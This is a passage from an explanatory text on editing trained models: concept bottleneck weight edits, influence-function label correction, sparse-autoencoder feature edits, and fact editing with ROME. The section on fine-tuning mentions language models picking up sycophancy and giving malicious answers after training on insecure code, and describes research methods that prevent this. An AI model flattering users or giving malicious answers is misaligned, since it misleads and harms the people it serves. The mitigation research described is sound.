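A gentler edit keeps the concept and changes its weights for two classes that the model confuses. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried this on a bottleneck model for ImageNet in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They had GPT-3 list candidate concepts for each class, trained the concept layer with CLIP's scores instead of human labels, and kept 4,505 concepts. The readout is linear and has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so a person can see which concepts led to a decision.

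The researchers start from one wrong decision. They pick a concept that is strongly active in the picture and that, from their own knowledge, matters for the right class and not for the wrong one. They then raise the right class's weight on that concept by Δw and lower the wrong class's weight by the same amount. If the concept's activation is a, this moves the balance between the two classes by 2·a·Δw. To overturn the wrong class's lead, D, and leave a margin, b, they need

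Δw = (D + b)/(2a).

In one picture, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. The researchers chose to edit the concept "made of rope or string", because hampers are more often woven. With invented numbers, if "shopping basket" leads by 0.6, the concept's activation is 2 and the margin is 0.2, then Δw is 0.2. The same change applies to every other picture. A picture of a shopping basket with a rope activation of 3 moves 1.2 points towards "hamper", twice the lead that the edit was meant to overturn. The researchers therefore look for concepts that are unusually active in the picture they want to correct, and they advise checking each edit on a validation set.

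Five edits of this kind repaired 38 decisions on the validation set and broke 17, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Oikarinen and colleagues note that they changed only ten of 4.5 million weights, and that the net gain equals 4.2% of the 500 validation pictures in the ten classes involved. But they chose these five edits because they helped, apparently on those same validation pictures, so a new edit would probably do worse.

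Oikarinen and colleagues edited weights only when the concept values looked right and the weights were at fault. In another case, the model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet because the encoder wrongly activated the concept "a hat". They had no easy way to repair the encoder, but changing that activation from 2.70 to 0 corrected the prediction. Lowering the bonnet's weight on "a hat" would also have corrected it, but would have made the model less likely to recognize real bonnets.

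### Penalising the wrong explanation

One way to repair an encoder is to continue training it with feedback about its reasons. A person looks at an explanation of a decision, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it, and marks what should not have counted. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

L = L_Y + μ·Σ(mⱼ·eⱼ)².

Here eⱼ measures how strongly part j of the input influenced the output, mⱼ is 1 if the person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. For the knee model, a radiologist would mark the artefact, and the loss would measure errors in the spur estimate instead of the grade. If the artefact's influence on the spur estimate is 0.7, it adds 0.49·μ to the loss, and training can reduce this penalty only by making the encoder rely less on the artefact. The radiologist doesn't mark real spurs as irrelevant, so the penalty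 doesn't discourage the encoder from using them.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) moved this feedback from pixels to concepts. It used computer-generated scenes in which a misleading property, such as the colour grey, coincided with a class during training. A pixel map can highlight a grey cube whether the model uses its size or its colour, so a person can't correct a reliance on colour by marking pixels. Letting people mark the property itself raised accuracy on test scenes without the misleading cue.

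The method needs the training data, some marked examples and further training, so it takes more work than changing a weight by hand. It also depends on the explanation being faithful to what the network does. A network can also satisfy the penalty by using the same cue somewhere else, as in the yellow-square example of Bontempelli and colleagues.

### Correcting the labels without retraining

Sometimes the encoder is wrong because its training labels were wrong. The direct remedy is to correct the labels and retrain, but retraining the knee model took Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) about five hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, they instead estimate the result of retraining from the model's existing weights.

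Their tool is the influence function, which estimates how the best weights would shift if part of the training data changed. For corrected concept labels, the new encoder is approximately

new g = g − H⁻¹·Σ[∇L_C(corrected label) − ∇L_C(old label)].

∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. H contains the loss's second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves. The sum gives the corrections' total push on the weights, and multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives how far the weights move.

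For example, suppose there is only one weight, θ, and the encoder produces the same output for four x-rays. Three are labeled 1 for "spur" and one is labeled 0. If the loss for each x-ray is ½(θ − c)², where c is its label, the best estimate is the average label, θ = 0.75. A radiologist then finds that one of the 1s should have been 0. The gradient for an x-ray is θ − c, so correcting this label changes its gradient from −0.25 to 0.75, a difference of 1. The curvature is 1 per x-ray, or 4 in total. The new estimate is therefore 0.75 − 1/4 = 0.5, which is exactly the average of the corrected labels.

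The answer is exact here because the loss is a parabola. In a deep network it is only an approximation. H is also too large and too irregular to invert directly, so Hu and colleagues use a stabilised estimate of H that takes less compute. They then update the readout in a second step of the same kind.

| Method | Knee F1 | Knee time | Bird F1 | Bird time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.8825 | 298 min | 0.7971 | 86 min |
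| Plain influence function | 0.8639 | 4.6 min | 0.7699 | 1.3 min |
| With the stabilised estimate | 0.8808 | 2.4 min | 0.7963 | 0.65 min |

By these timings, the better version is well over a hundred times faster than retraining. The paper's text gives its running time as 22–30% of retraining's, but the paper's table contradicts this.

The results show that the update does no general harm, but they don't show that it repairs a particular kind of error. The researchers altered one randomly chosen concept label for 3% of the training examples, which is 0.3% of all concept labels in the knee data. A model without the update might have scored almost the same, but the comparison doesn't include one.

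Another experiment did check whether the update worked as intended. The researchers updated a trained model to remove the influence of 200 bird photographs, then measured how much the model still treated them like training data. On their measure, training photographs averaged 0.0635 and unseen ones 0.0495. The removed photographs averaged 0.0521 after the update, which eliminated about four fifths of the difference. This is more direct evidence that an update reaches its target than the retrieval of similar passages in Steerling-8B.

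Hu and colleagues propose adding to the training set the cases that an expert corrected at test time, which would make the corrections last. But the method imitates retraining, and retraining on one more x-ray among 36,369 would hardly change the encoder. By contrast, the example above had only four labels, so correcting one moved the estimate by a quarter. To change how the knee model handles the artefact, a hospital would probably need to collect many x-rays that contain it, or give the few it has much more weight.

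### Finding features to edit in an ordinary network

An ordinary network has no concept weights to delete, so *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) first uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Flovik uses no concept labels, but does use class labels to find the feature most active for each class, and looks at pictures to work out what each feature represents.

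The edit then rescales the weights of the network's last layer. To suppress a feature, it replaces each weight on activation j with

w·max(0, 1 − α·|cⱼ|),

where cⱼ is how much the feature contributes to that activation and α sets the strength. A plus sign in place of the minus enhances the feature. In an invented example, the class "church" has weights of 2 and 1 on two activations, and the church feature contributes 0.8 to the first and 0.1 to the second. With α = 1 the weights become 0.4 and 0.9. A picture in which both activations are 1 had a church score of 3 and now has 1.3. The change is permanent, so it needs no extra computation when the model runs.

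Flovik also measures how much a decision relies on the feature by calculating how strong the suppression must be to bring the picture's score to zero. A quick estimate divides the score by Σ|cⱼ|·wⱼ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation. In the example, that gives 3/1.7, or about 1.8. The strength actually needed is 10, because the first weight reaches zero early and the second shrinks slowly. The estimate is a lower bound that was reasonably close for the convolutional network Flovik tested but much too low for the transformer.

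On a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left accuracy on the other classes nearly unchanged. This is good control, but it disables a class without correcting any mistakes. Enhancing a "tower" feature came closer to a repair. It raised accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but slightly lowered accuracy on chainsaws, which would be hard to predict from the feature's name.

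With 100 classes, the features overlapped more and strong edits did more damage to other classes. Steering the activations along the same feature gave nearly the same pattern, so Flovik attributes the damage to the features rather than the editing method. Flovik could suppress every class in networks trained on small batches of images, but even strong edits failed to suppress some classes in networks trained on large batches.

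### Editing activations while the weights are learning

A developer can also use an activation edit to influence how fine-tuning changes the weights. The edit is active only during fine-tuning, but the resulting weights differ from those ordinary fine-tuning would have produced, so the effect remains when the developer removes the edit and reruns the model.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used this to stop language models from picking up bad traits such as sycophancy. They defined a trait's direction as the difference between a model's average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. Then they added this direction to the activations during fine-tuning. To see why adding a trait can prevent it, suppose the fine-tuning data reward a level of 3 along the direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until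 they produce 3. If the developer adds the 3 herself throughout training, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction, and the level returns to 0 when she stops adding it. In the paper's tests, this reduced the unwanted shifts and preserved the models' general abilities better than steering them after training.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and removes the unwanted direction. If u is a direction of length 1, every training step uses

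h′ = h − (h·u)·u

in place of the activations h. The network can't lower its loss by using that direction, so it has to learn the task some other way. One test concerned models that learn to write insecure code and then also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

Neither method needs new training examples of the wanted behaviour, but someone has to identify the unwanted direction beforehand. Both methods prevent fine-tuning from introducing a fault, which is easier than repairing one already in the weights.

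*Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step repair of a weather forecasting model that did poorly on typhoons. Typhoons are so rare that ordinary fine-tuning on them tends to make other forecasts worse.

1. Decompose the activations at one layer into features with a sparse autoencoder.
2. On a small set of extreme-weather cases, find the features whose values would have to change most to reduce the forecast error.
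3. Train a small added module, m, that contributes to the layer only where at least one of those features exceeds its threshold: h′ = h + (1 or 0)·m(h).

Over 72 hours, the error in the predicted pressure at the typhoon's centre fell by 9.3%, and the error in maximum wind speed by 4.8%. Other variables hardly changed. To check that the choice of features mattered, the researchers repeated the training with features chosen at random, and with a module that was always on.

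| Version | Average error in typhoon pressure (pascals) |
|---|---|
| Features chosen by their effect on the error | 86.5 |
| Features chosen by a simpler statistical method | 88.1 |
| Module always on | 91.4 |
| Features chosen at random | 93.9 |

The switch protects other inputs by leaving the layer's output unchanged wherever the chosen features are inactive. This protection is incomplete because later layers combine information from neighbouring places and each forecast becomes the input to the next. The chosen features also aren't all specific to typhoons. A multimodal language model labelled one "transient waves", a pattern of troughs and ridges in the westerly winds of the middle latitudes.

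### Does an activation edit show where to change the weights?

Work on facts in language models shows that even when changing certain activations fixes an answer, changing the weights in the same place can be a mistake.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model retrieves a fact.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations.
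2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

The largest recoveries at the subject's last word came in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore changed a weight matrix there, with a method called ROME. It treats the matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key, k, which represents the subject. In the simplified form that Flovik adapted for image classifiers, the update is

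W′ = W + (v* − Wk)·kᵀ/‖k‖²,

where v* is the value that would lead to the new answer. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, so the edit works for this subject. (In Flovik's tests, this version suppressed a class about as well as SALVE did.)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit. They traced many facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and edited the same facts at different layers with several methods. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to a fact should work best at the layers where restoring the activations brings that fact back. They found essentially no such relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact.

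They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one variant, the edit had to make the model produce the original answer despite the noise. The tracing results helped predict success in this variant, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

This result can arise because tracing finds where information is present, whereas an edit needs a place where new information can override it with little damage. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose, in an invented case, that an early layer adds 3 units of "Paris" and a later layer adds nothing. Restoring the early layer's output brings "Paris" back, so tracing points to the early layer. But a developer can change the answer just as reliably by editing the later layer's weights so that it subtracts 3 units of "Paris" and adds 3 of "Rome". The later layer may even be the better place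 to edit if the activations that reach it distinguish the Eiffel Tower more sharply from other landmarks.

Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is, despite the result from Hase and colleagues. A radiologist can also still tell encoder errors from readout errors by correcting every concept, but that check doesn't identify which of the encoder's many layers the developer should retrain. Similarly, in the Claude experiments, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer, but the layers where that replacement worked are only a reasonable first guess for where to edit the weights.

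#### Later support and dissent

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They optimised activation edits at different places and found that edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as edits at those picked by a localisation method. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

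Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they distinguish methods that look for parts of a network that preserve its output, such as causal tracing, from methods that first work out which parts look up a fact and which merely pass it on. Fine-tuning only the look-up parts produced edits that held up better when the question was reworded, were harder to undo by further training, and had fewer side effects. This is evidence against the broader conclusion that knowing how a model works doesn't help in changing it, though it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested causal tracing. The typhoon result is also evidence against that conclusion, although those researchers used the features to decide when a change should apply, not which layer to change.

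### What else changes along with a fact

ROME's formula shows that an edit can also affect other subjects. For another subject with key k₂, the edit shifts the matrix's output by (k·k₂)/‖k‖² times the shift for the intended subject. For example, if the Eiffel Tower's key has length 1 and its dot product with the Louvre's key is 0.3, the Louvre receives 30% of the shift towards Rome. The full version of ROME takes account of the keys that the matrix usually receives and chooses an update that disturbs them less, but it can't avoid the problem entirely because real keys overlap.

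An edit can also change too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also direct visitors to a Roman airport. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences of this sort and found that the editing methods of the time often changed the fact but not what follows from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, but the change lasts only as long as the prompt.

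Damage can also build up over repeated edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made successive edits to the same model with ROME and a successor called MEMIT. The model gradually lost earlier edits and some of its ability to do other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. A developer who checks only the newest fact after each edit would miss the gradual phase, so every check needs to include the earlier corrections and a fixed set of unrelated tasks.
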